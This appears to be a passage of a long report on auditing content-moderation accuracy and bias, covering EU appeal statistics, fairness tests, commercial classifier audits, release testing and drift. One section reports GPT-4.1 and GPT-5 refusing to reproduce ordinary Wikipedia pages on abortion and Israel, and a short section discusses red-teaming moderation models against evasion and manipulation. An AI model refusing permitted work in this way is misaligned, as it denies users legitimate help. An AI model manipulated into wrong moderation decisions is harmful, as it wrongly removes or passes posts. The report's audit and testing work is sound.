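The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (17 February 2026) reports that users in the EU had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

That 30% is a share of the decisions that users chose to contest, so it is not an error rate. Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 show how much the choice of denominator matters. The last two columns are calculated from Meta's counts.

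| Facebook rule (EU) | Removals | Complaints | Restored after complaint | Restored, as share of complaints | Restored, as share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 312,166 | 54,020 | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 | 105,829 | 27% | 1.0% |
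| All rules | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

Appeals against spam removals succeeded more often than appeals against harassment removals, but Facebook restored a much smaller share of the content it had removed as spam. Few people appeal spam removals, and those who do may have good reason.

The last column comes closer to meeting the test's conditions but doesn't meet them either. Some complaints and restorations relate to removals from earlier periods, and Meta says that "not all restores are errors". Facebook's report also gives no error budget to compare the shares with. Still, the figures suggest that, under at least some rules, reversals can be numerous enough to exceed a budget of a few percent. Agarwal and colleagues could not show this from theory alone.

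The Commission's total also mixes posts with accounts. For Instagram in the same six months, Meta (2025) counted 11.9 million complaints about terminated accounts and 1.5 million about removed posts. Wrongly closing many accounts could raise a platform's combined reversal rate even if it rarely removed posts by mistake.

Meta also reports an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, as an indicator of accuracy. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. A platform that set its error budget from such a rate couldn't use reversals to test that budget, because both would come from the same records.

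A user who disagrees with a platform's decision can also take it to an independent dispute body certified under the DSA. The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This figure isn't an error rate either, because the cases are a tiny, self-selected group, and many come from people who had already lost an appeal to the platform and felt strongly enough to continue.

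A moderation decision can also count as overturned when nobody reviewed the post on appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions by one such body between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform didn't supply the content and the centre found for the user by default, mostly in disputes about suspended accounts. Where the centre could review the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. Including the defaults would raise that to 88%. The 59% also combines removals, suspensions and complaints about posts left up. For harassment and bullying removals alone, the centre overturned 17 of the 40 decisions it reviewed.

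These outside decisions are most useful to an auditor as evidence of mistakes that the platform's own appeals missed. If the platform upheld a removal and an outside body correctly found it wrongful, the platform's reversals understate its errors, so the minimum remains valid. But an auditor can't use these cases to tell how many of the appeals the platform granted were mistakes or favours, because users don't take appeals they have won to a dispute body. The outside decisions also aren't binding, so the platform may ignore them. Meta implemented them in 32% of Facebook disputes and 23% of Instagram disputes in the first half of 2025, so an auditor who looked only at restored posts would miss the decisions Meta didn't implement.

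## Testing for unequal error rates across groups and languages

The October sample put the invented platform's rate of wrongful removals at 6%. Suppose 950,000 of the month's 1 million removals were in its main language, where 5% were wrong, and the other 50,000 were in a smaller language, where 25% were wrong. That makes 47,500 + 12,500 = 60,000 wrongful removals, or 6% of the total. The overall rate doesn't show that a removal in the smaller language is five times as likely to be wrong as one in the main language.

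A random sample of 2,000 removals would include only about 100 in the smaller language, so its estimated error rate would be uncertain by about 8.5 percentage points either way. The auditors would still notice a gap as wide as 5% versus 25%. But if the smaller language's true error rate were 10%, twice the main language's, they would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.

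The remedy is to oversample the smaller language, for example by drawing 1,000 removals from each.

| Design | Sampled, main language | Sampled, smaller language | Margin, main | Margin, smaller | Margin, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1,900 | 100 | ±1.0 | ±8.5 | ±1.0 |
| Equal samples | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±1.4 | ±2.7 | ±1.3 |

With equal samples from each language, the chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 5% rises to about 99%. The estimate of the overall error rate, weighted by each language's share of removals, becomes slightly less certain, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

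### Comparing error rates by group

An auditor who can't sample more posts may be unable to tell whether a gap in error rates is real. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and tested it on 790 clips. The classifier wrongly flagged 4 of 46 safe English clips and 2 of the 12 safe clips whose language the software couldn't identify. The gap is 8 percentage points, but the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size. For an 80% chance, the gap would have had to be 36 to 41 points. The lack of a significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that the classifier is fair.

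Testing many groups can produce false positives. An auditor who compares every pair of 20 languages makes 190 comparisons, and on average nine or ten of them would look significant at the usual 5% level even if every language had the same error rate. Subasi and Chudziak therefore used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

Subasi and Chudziak also looked for unequal treatment before the classifier made any decision. The software reads only the first 64 word pieces (fragments of words) of a clip's speech and on-screen text. The median English clip kept 76% of its text, and the median Vietnamese clip kept 57%. The researchers attribute the gap to the way the software splits Vietnamese, but it produces only 6.9% more pieces per character, which seems too little to explain the whole gap. Vietnamese clips may also contain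 more text. The researchers did not test whether a longer limit would change any decisions. Auditors should still look for limits like this, because they can measure the effect on every clip and engineers can easily change the setting.

According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), comparing error rates across groups assumes that the labels are right for every group and that no group's posts include more borderline cases than another's. If reviewers misread one dialect, or if one community jokes in ways that look like abuse, that will account for part of the measured gap.

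Auditors also need to say whether they are grouping errors by who wrote the post or by whom it attacks. A wrongful removal harms the author, while a missed violation harms the target, and the two may belong to different groups.

### Why equal precision and equal false-positive rates can conflict

The 5% and 25% are shares of removals. Someone who follows the rules may care more about the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the system removes. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 104 million of October's 501 million posts were in the smaller language.

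| | Main language | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 397 million | 104 million |
| Removals | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 47,500 | 12,500 |
| Precision | 95% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 0.012% | 0.012% |

The system is equally likely to remove a harmless post in either language, but a removal in the smaller language is five times as likely to be wrong. If recall is the same in both, the difference arises because harassment is rarer in the smaller language, so harmless posts make up a larger share of removals.

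Now suppose the platform raises the smaller language's threshold until precision there is also 95%, and happens to lose no correct removals. It would wrongly remove about 2,000 posts in that language instead of 12,500. A harmless post in the main language would then be about six times as likely to be removed as one in the smaller language.

The conflict follows from the definitions. For any group:

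false-positive rate = recall × prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision

If a moderation system has the same recall and precision for two groups, but violations are more common in one of them, that group must have the higher false-positive rate, unless the system never removes a harmless post. The platform could equalise precision and the false-positive rate by letting recall differ, but the gap in recall would be absurdly large. If the system caught 62% of harassment in the smaller language, it could catch only about 10% in the main one.

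The platform therefore has to choose which rate to equalise, preferably before anyone sees the results. The 3% error budget limits wrongful removals as a share of all removals, and both languages exceed it. The false-positive rate is probably a better measure of whether one community faces a greater risk of being silenced. But calculating it requires a sample of the posts left up, and it can mislead if reviewers wrongly label one group's harmless posts as harassment, because those removals would then count as correct.

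### Changing only the identity term

An auditor can test a classifier for bias by scoring two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "My neighbour is gay" and "My neighbour is straight". Neither sentence is abusive, so any difference in score comes from the identity term.

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services with 34 pairs of neutral terms, using about 25,700 sentence pairs built from templates and 9,200 based on real posts. All five services gave higher hate scores to sentences with LGBTQIA+ terms. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white". A model can learn such patterns from its training data. In one of the datasets the study used, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral minority terms were labelled as hate speech.

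A change in score matters only if it changes what happens to the post. On the invented platform, adding 0.24 to a score of 0.50 sends a harmless post to a reviewer, because the review threshold is 0.70. A post that scores 0.20 would stay below the threshold after the same increase. Auditors should therefore count changed outcomes as well as changed scores.

Term swaps miss abuse that never names its target. They also fail when the new term changes the meaning, as replacing "Gay" with "Straight" does in "Gay couples fought for the right to marry". Like other hand-picked tests, they don't measure how many real users lose posts because of such errors.

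### Test suites for slurs, reclaimed terms and counter-speech

*HateCheck* (2020) is a set of short English sentences that tests hate-speech classifiers on one skill at a time. A table in *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists 144 cases that use a slur as an insult, 81 with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use about themselves, and 173 with counter-speech that quotes hate in order to condemn it. A classifier that just flags offensive words will do well on the first kind and badly on the other two kinds.

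Translating a test suite can remove the tests that matter most. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, drops tests for reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) also omits them from its 13,579 validated test cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It also has no tests designed for posts that mix two languages, although such posts are common in Southeast Asia and people use them to evade moderation.

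The suite still shows large differences between languages. Ng and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model tested, scored 89 out of 100 in Indonesian and 80 in Thai. Pangea, an open model whose multilingual training left out Tagalog, scored 74 in Vietnamese and 54 in Tagalog. Models without extra training generally did worst on counter-speech. Further training on labelled social media posts raised Pangea's Tagalog score by 14 points, but similar training lowered another model's Mandarin score by 12. A fix for one language therefore needs testing in the others.

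The expected answers also have to match the platform's rule. The invented platform's public rule bans quoted abuse even when the target is the one quoting it, so a classifier that correctly removes counter-speech that quotes abuse would fail HateCheck. The auditors should change the expected answer for these cases before they count errors.

### When the platform doesn't know users' ethnicity or religion

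Most platforms don't record their users' ethnicity or religion, and privacy law may restrict them from doing so. Auditors can run term swaps and test suites without this information, and they have several imperfect options for comparing real decisions.

Language is the easiest grouping to test, and the DSA already requires very large platforms to report accuracy by official EU language. Subasi and Chudziak's classifier detected each clip's language and then discarded the result, so they only had to save it. They kept the 74 clips with no identified language as a separate group, since leaving them out could have hidden a problem. But language is a crude substitute for ethnicity or religion, because comparing languages would not show whether a religious minority that writes in the main language faces a different error rate.

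Reviewers can also record which group a post mentions or attacks. This would show whether the platform wrongly removes posts about Muslims more often than posts about Christians, without anyone knowing who wrote them. It wouldn't show whether Muslim users lose more posts.

To test whether error rates differ across groups, the platform could ask a random sample of users to state their background voluntarily, keep the answers separate from the moderation team's data, and publish only totals. People who answer may differ from those who refuse, and few will have had a post removed. If 1% of users had a post removed in October, 50,000 answers would include only about 500 from those users.

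Guessing ethnicity from names or photographs would give much larger samples, but the guesses may be wrong more often for some groups than for others. Subasi and Chudziak declined to infer demographics for this reason. Meta (2024) said it had tested a method called Race Data Measurement to see whether it could compare users' experiences across race and ethnicity. Meta gave no results and said it was exploring further options.

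### Five commercial moderation services

Many smaller websites buy moderation scores from other companies. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five such services, using four datasets of hateful and harmless text. They compared error rates, swapped identity terms and measured how much each word contributed to a wrong score.

The table shows two of the datasets. Civil Comments contains longer and mostly explicit comments, while SBIC focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

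| Service | Harmless flagged, Civil Comments | Hateful missed, Civil Comments | Harmless flagged, SBIC | Hateful missed, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

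All five services missed hate more often when it was implied, and OpenAI's and Perspective missed over half of the implied hate. Google's missed little explicit hate, but only because it flagged most content. Perspective's good results on Civil Comments may overstate how well it performs, since its developer also published that dataset.

Some differences between groups were extreme. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, although half of the 400 were harmless. Individual words may be the cause. In the word-by-word analysis, terms such as "gay" and "jews" pushed harmless sentences towards a hate label, and cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful ones to pass.

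The researchers then read about 2,000 of the mistakes to classify their causes. They judged that 2% to 13% of each service's supposed false positives were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not hateful. Incorrect benchmark labels therefore account for some of the measured error, but not nearly enough to explain Google's result.

The audit covered only English, and the services have probably changed since 2024. Half of the text in each dataset was hateful, so the results can't be used to calculate precision on a real platform, where violations are rare. A customer might also choose a different threshold or have people review the flagged posts.

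### Twitch's AutoMod

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, a moderation tool that streamers on the video site Twitch can switch on for viewers' chat during their broadcasts. The researchers set every discrimination filter to its strictest level and used bots to send more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. They sent the comments in private channels so that nobody else would see them.

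AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful messages. On two datasets of implied hate, it blocked only 6% to 7%. The researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced each group's neutral name with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110, which is strong evidence that it relies heavily on slurs.

Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words when the speaker clearly means to empower someone. To test this, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write about ten harmless sentences with each. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. One example called for all LGBTQ people to live freely. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the roughly 200 sentences reuse the same 20 phrases and so are not independent tests, and because the researchers picked phrases likely to cause trouble. The results show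 that AutoMod handles such phrases badly, but not how often ordinary users run into the problem.

AutoMod also ignored the surrounding conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones.

Shukla and colleagues tested only English, and mostly sent unrelated messages rather than real conversations. They used labels from the datasets' creators, whose definition of hate may differ from Twitch's. A low score for AutoMod does not measure moderation on Twitch as a whole, because streamers' human moderators may remove what the filter misses. Both this audit and the one of commercial services found that the systems relied on particular words and were weak at detecting implied hate. That agreement is reassuring, but both audits used SBIC and ToxiGen, so an error in those datasets would affect both.

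### What an insider could add

The Twitch researchers noticed that some messages vanished before reaching AutoMod, and inferred that Twitch has a separate list of blocked words. This filter accounted for about 37% of the blocked hate against Black people in one test, compared with 6% for hate against Jewish people and 9% for hate against Muslims. An auditor at Twitch could read the list, see who maintains it and check which groups' slurs are missing.

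An insider could also sample real chats, with the messages before and after each of the filter's decisions, and count how many channels use each setting and how often human moderators reverse those decisions. That would give error rates for the messages people actually send, including those in languages the researchers didn't test.

When a platform buys moderation from a provider, each company holds only some of the records needed to test for bias. The provider can inspect the training data and the model's version history, and the platform knows its own threshold and what its reviewers did with each flagged post. Neither company can trace a biased decision from training label to removal on its own, so the platform should secure access to the provider's test results in its contract.

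### Arabic and Hebrew moderation at Meta

In May 2021, during an outbreak of violence in Israel and Palestine, users complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing Palestinian posts. The Oversight Board recommended that an independent body examine whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, which published its review on 22 September 2022 (BSR, 2022).

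BSR had much better access than most outsiders. It interviewed Meta's staff and affected groups, and examined internal data on cases, removals by software and reviewers, and account restrictions. But Meta had no figures for how common violations were in each country, so nobody could say how much enforcement there should have been. BSR also considered the data too unreliable to publish in detail. It therefore gave no error rates in its report, and wrote that the report should not be considered an audit.

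BSR found wrongful removals and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Wrongful enforcement per user was greater in Arabic, while missed violations appeared to be greater in Hebrew. Meta's software also detected potentially violating Arabic content at a much higher rate than Hebrew content. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff shortly before the crisis.

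BSR suggested that Meta investigate two possible causes of the Arabic errors. The classifiers may have been less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because they had learned from reviewers who misunderstood the dialect, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who spoke a different one. In a clearer failure, a worker at an outside contractor added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, apparently confusing a mosque with an armed group, and Meta hid the hashtag from search results. BSR found no intentional bias, but it found unintentional bias, meaning that neutral-looking policies and processes had affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

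The per-user comparison is limited evidence about the classifiers because it adjusts for the number of speakers but not for how much they posted or how often their posts broke a rule. If Arabic speakers posted far more during the crisis, they could have had more wrongful removals per person even if every harmless post in either language faced the same risk. That would still be a burden on them, but it would need a different fix. Labelled samples of removed and remaining posts in both languages would have helped to distinguish unequal error rates from differences in posting.

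BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) agreed to implement ten and partly implement four, promised to assess six, and declined one. Meta (2023) listed the work on a Hebrew classifier as complete. Asked to assess the accuracy of its Arabic enforcement against dangerous organisations, it said it already did so but gave no results. 7amleh (2023), a Palestinian digital-rights group, welcomed the Hebrew classifier and called for full implementation of the recommendations. In an October 2024 joint letter, published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), twelve civil society organisations accused Meta of still removing too much Palestine-related content and failing to moderate hostile speech in Hebrew.

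In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, although its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation. One was still in progress, and Meta had stopped work on the other four. The most relevant change came in November 2024, when Meta began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update includes no error rates from before or after the change.

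Meta also abandoned the proposal to track how much hateful content attacks each protected group, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources and other priorities. BSR had found in 2022 that Meta could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased during the crisis, because it didn't record which groups hateful posts attacked.

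## Testing new versions and watching the live system

The October audit measured one version of the invented platform's system. In November the platform withdraws the faulty guideline about a target's whereabouts and retrains its harassment classifier on corrected labels. That should save posts like the library photograph but may also cause new errors, so the platform has to test the new version before release and keep checking it afterwards.

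### Releasing a retrained classifier

Engineers start by replaying past decisions. They run the new classifier on the 2,000 removed posts and 8,000 posts left up that experts labelled for October, leaving out any used to train it. Replay takes few resources and can't harm users. If the new version still removes the library post, the team can fix it before testing further.

However, the labelled posts are too few to rule out a large rise in wrongful removals. The 4,000 low-scoring ones represent 450 million posts. Even if the new version removed none of the 4,000, it could still remove up to 0.075% of all low-scoring posts, or about 337,000 a month, nearly all of them harmless. By comparison, the whole system made about 60,000 wrongful removals in October.

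The next step is shadow mode, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the new version logging what it would have done while the old one still acts. On the invented platform, the new classifier would score about 16 million live posts a day, and a surge in would-be removals would show up immediately. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week shadow run at Pinterest for a model that screens images for quality problems. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, in tests on AI agents that control robots, 40% of the faults detected appeared only in shadow mode, though the share could be quite different for moderation.

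Experts then review the posts on which the two versions disagree, without knowing which version would have removed them. Suppose a month in shadow mode produces these results, with 500 posts sampled from each kind of disagreement.

| Who would remove the post | Posts | Wrongful in sample | Estimated wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 100,000 | 200 of 500 | 40,000 |
| New version only | 60,000 | 50 of 500 | 6,000 |
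| Both | 900,000 | Not sampled | 20,000 |

The new version would make 34,000 fewer wrongful removals, give or take about 4,600. Separate random samples of 500 removals from each version would have given a margin of error of about 25,000, because most of the labels would have gone to posts that both versions remove. The new version would also miss 60,000 violations that the old one caught and catch 54,000 that the old one missed. Leadership has to decide whether missing 6,000 more violations overall is acceptable.

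This review measures the difference between the versions well, but not the new version's error rate. The 20,000 in the last row is October's 60,000 minus the 40,000 that the new version avoids, and the October estimate was uncertain by 10,000. The new error rate is probably about 2.7%, but it could be anywhere from 1.5% to 3.9%. Checking whether the new version meets the 3% error budget requires a fresh sample of its removals, including those on which both versions agree.

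### A small share of traffic, and conditions for stopping

The platform next has to run a canary release, in which the new version acts on a small share of users, because users can appeal only removals that actually happen. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic and monitoring it for 24–48 hours. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) reports that Roblox, a games platform, tested part of a new search system on 10% of its traffic for four days, after a week in shadow mode.

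A moderation test probably needs to run longer than 48 hours. In that time, 5% of the invented platform's users would have about 3,200 posts removed. Only about 160 of those would be in the smaller language, which accounts for 5% of all removals, and few appeals would be finished. Two weeks seems a more sensible minimum.

The team should write down the conditions for stopping before the release begins. For a 5% release, they might include:

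- removals per user run 10% above or below those of everyone else for a full day;
- after a week, users win appeals against the new version's removals at a rate 25% above everyone else's;
- experts find that any major language has clearly more wrongful removals than before;
- the log fails to record the model version, threshold or prompt behind a decision.

The engineer on duty should be able to stop the release without asking anyone, but restarting it should require approval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises full deployment only after the team has tested both monitoring and rollback. Rolling back doesn't restore the posts that the faulty version removed, so the platform has to find them all and check them again, which is possible only if each decision carries a version number.

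### Changes to thresholds, rules and prompts

Lowering the removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 changes no code, but it can remove thousands more posts, so it needs the same tests as a new model. Replacing the model while keeping the threshold can have a similar effect, because two models may give a score of 0.95 to very different posts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on seven sets of safety examples and found all of them overconfident. Among the five models in the main ranking, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from about 13 to 37 percentage points.

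A team that checks only average accuracy can miss the effects of editing a prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to sort requests for music playlists into moderation categories, with several versions of the same policy text. One version differed mainly in punctuation and another was more concise. These two had almost the same average accuracy, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they produced different answers for some requests, and their accuracy differed within categories.

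*Case as Judge* (2026) also warns that minor changes in policy wording can alter decisions on unchanged content. It proposes comparing each new post with stored past cases and deciding by a vote based on the labels of similar ones. A policy change would then mean relabelling cases rather than rewriting a prompt, so the platform would need to test the relabelling instead.

Palla and colleagues want platforms to keep a history of every prompt, with the reason for each change, but worry that documenting every small edit would be too much work. A platform could log all edits automatically and replay a large set of past posts to decide how much testing each edit needs. If a new comma changes no decisions, a short canary release may be enough. If it changes 2% of them, the team should treat the edit like a new classifier. *AURA* (2026) describes a similar practice for a system that diagnoses faults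 in recommendation software. The system's engineers keep versions of their prompts, recheck them against past results before a model upgrade, and make a named person responsible for every change that ships.

### Monitoring for drift

Error rates can also change without a new release, which engineers call drift. Users invent new insults, an election changes what people argue about, and reviewers slip into new habits.

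Suppose experts label 500 randomly chosen removals every week. They find about 30 wrongful removals if the error rate is 6%, and about 45 if it is 9%. Chance alone often moves the count by up to ten in either direction, so a standard comparison with the previous week detects a rise from 6% to 9% only 44% of the time. If that comparison misses the rise, later ones will probably miss it too, because they compare 9% with 9%. A slow rise of a quarter of a point a week for three months would look like noise in every comparison.

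With about 1,200 labels a week, the chance of detection rises to 80%. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline of 6% also improves detection and requires fewer labels. The platform can also use a cumulative test, which adds up small excesses from week to week. The auditors start at zero, add each week's wrongful removals and subtract 37, roughly midway between 30 and 45. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero, and if it reaches 10, they raise an alarm. Four weeks with 40 errors each would trigger the alarm, even though none of those weeks would stand out on its own.

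| Test | Rise caught in first week | Caught by second week | Typical time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous week, 500 labels | 44% | 46% | 9 months |
| Previous week, 1,200 labels | 80% | 82% | 9 months |
| Fixed 6% baseline, 500 labels | 76% | 94% | 8 months |
| Cumulative, 500 labels | 40% | 79% | 7 years |

The cumulative test is slower than the fixed baseline but gives far fewer false alarms. A platform that monitors 50 combinations of rule and language would get more than one false alarm a week from the fixed baseline. The last two rows assume that the true starting rate is exactly 6%. A poor estimate of that rate would make both tests less reliable.

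Appeals provide much larger numbers. Users eventually won appeals against about 10,600 of the removals made in each week of October. If wrongful removals rose by half and people appealed as before, the weekly figure would rise to about 15,900, a change far too large to be chance. The auditors should group reversals by the date of the removal, because a backlog in the appeals team could otherwise look like a change in moderation. However, appeals arrive late, and their number can rise just because the platform has made the appeal button easier to find. It is therefore best to use appeals to detect a possible increase in errors, and the random sample to check whether it is real.

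None of these tests would detect a rise in missed violations, so the auditors also need regular samples of the posts left up. Gao and colleagues explain that Pinterest's reviewers check the items the screening model sends them but only an audit sample of those it passes. A model retrained only on reviewed items can miss the same kinds of problems as the old one. Choosing the retraining examples more carefully reduced the share of quality problems missed from 17.7% to 13.3% in monthly tests on six months of past data, with half the items passing unreviewed.

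### Language models as live moderators

When a platform rents a language model from another company, the model can change to a new version without the platform releasing anything itself. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, looked for such changes in the summer of 2025. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce the text. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which scores text for harmful content.

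The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the pages, and their refusal rates changed over time. In late August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers mention political events at the time as a possible cause but have no evidence of a link.

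These percentages come from at most about ten pages per topic, and the increase for abortion amounted to two pages. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some requests 100 times with GPT-4.1. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular monitoring. A single run can therefore give a misleading answer for a borderline page.

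Refusing to repeat an encyclopaedia article is also different from removing a user's post. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the text's length. The moderation endpoint, the only tool in the study built for moderation, stayed constant between public updates. The study is good evidence that a rented model's behaviour can change without notice, but it can't show how often such changes lead to wrongful removals.

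A platform can detect such changes by rerunning a fixed set of posts, as Pinterest does to check its labelling model. It should run each post many times at the start, because if a model removes a post in 75 of 100 runs, two single runs will give different results 37.5% of the time. Without that baseline, the team could mistake ordinary variation between runs for a new version.

A platform that runs its own copy of a model has more control. Hu tested small models with fixed settings and found that their error rates barely changed across random seeds. But stable error rates can still be high. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that rules supplied as prompts aren't stable enough by themselves and need thorough evaluation.

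### Testing resistance to evasion

Some users disguise abuse or write text to manipulate a language model's decision. Palla and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and say it requires both engineers and people who understand policy and society.

The testers take posts that the system correctly removes, alter them without changing the meaning for a human reader, and count how many it still catches. They should make similar changes to harmless posts, since a fix that catches more disguised abuse may also remove more innocent jokes. The platform should restrict access to the successful attacks and add new ones regularly, or engineers may train the system to pass a familiar test. To learn how often real users evade the system, auditors need to look for disguised abuse in the random samples of posts left up.

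### Meta's comparison with human reviewers

In November 2026, Meta repeated to the Guardian its claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Meta employees told the newspaper that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026).

Both accounts could be true, because the 13% is an average. Suppose human reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in every language. If the AI is wrong 8% of the time in languages that make up 90% of the test, and 15% of the time in the rest, its average error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%. That is 13% fewer mistakes than the human reviewers make overall, although users of the other languages face 50% more.

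In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, Meta attributes the figures to "the latest tests". But Meta had already given the Financial Times the same two figures in June, as The Decoder reported, and a spokesman repeated them in July. Around June, Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so it is unclear which model the figures describe, or whether Meta repeated the test after the switch.

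It is also unclear how Meta defines a correct decision. Meta says it compares its AI systems with its most experienced reviewers before deployment. If those reviewers' decisions serve as the right answers, the AI scores better when it copies their mistakes. That risk is greater because, according to heise online, the models learned partly from human decisions on appeals.

A convincing test would begin with a random sample of live posts, including posts that nobody had flagged. The AI and ordinary reviewers would judge these posts using the same evidence. As in the October audit, experts would then decide the right answers from the public rule alone, without seeing either decision. Meta would need to publish the actual error rates, counting wrongful removals and missed violations separately.

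The sample size needed depends on whether both sides judge the same posts. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8.7%, Meta would need about 7,900 decisions from each side if they judged different posts. If they judged the same posts, and one side was right and the other wrong on 5% of them, about 2,300 posts would be enough. Meta would need a sample that large for each language in which it wanted to claim such an improvement. It should also report results by rule, by model version and by whether the decision was a first review or an appeal.

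Meta's early results suggest large differences between rules. In March, Meta said its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the 13% average includes that category, the improvement elsewhere must be smaller, and some categories could be worse. Meta also said the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but they may not moderate all of those languages accurately.

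The evidence against Meta's claim is limited too. Employees may see failures that an average hides, but they have not supplied error rates. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Some of the increase could come from more people reporting cases to the group. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the New York Times found five wrongful bans, which Meta attributed to its older tools. If Meta is right, those cases provide little evidence about the newer systems. Meta's claim is plausible as an average, but it doesn't address the employees' complaint about languages other than English.

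### The late-2025 bug

In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives. Meta didn't say how long the problem lasted, which rules it affected or whether a new release had caused it.

If a release did cause the problem, shadow mode or a canary release could have caught it. On the invented platform, a bug that doubled wrongful removals would add about 1,900 wrongful removals a day. In shadow mode, these would appear as disagreements between the two versions, and no user would lose a post to the bug. In a 5% canary release, the bug would wrongly remove about 100 posts a day until the team stopped the release.

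If the fault arose in the live system, the weekly sample would probably miss it. One bad day would raise the week's error rate from 6% to 6.8%, an increase that even the fixed-baseline test would detect only about one time in eight. Total removals would be only 6% higher that day. Successful appeals against that day's removals would be the clearest sign, doubling from about 1,500 to 3,000. They would reveal the fault only after some delay, but they would help the platform find the affected posts.

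### Errors affecting political accounts in autumn 2026

On 17 October 2026, during a national day of action by the US protest movement No Kings, Meta suspended the movement's Instagram account for about 90 minutes. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, Meta said its network security systems had detected a Claude tool (software built on Anthropic's AI model) reading profiles and posts.

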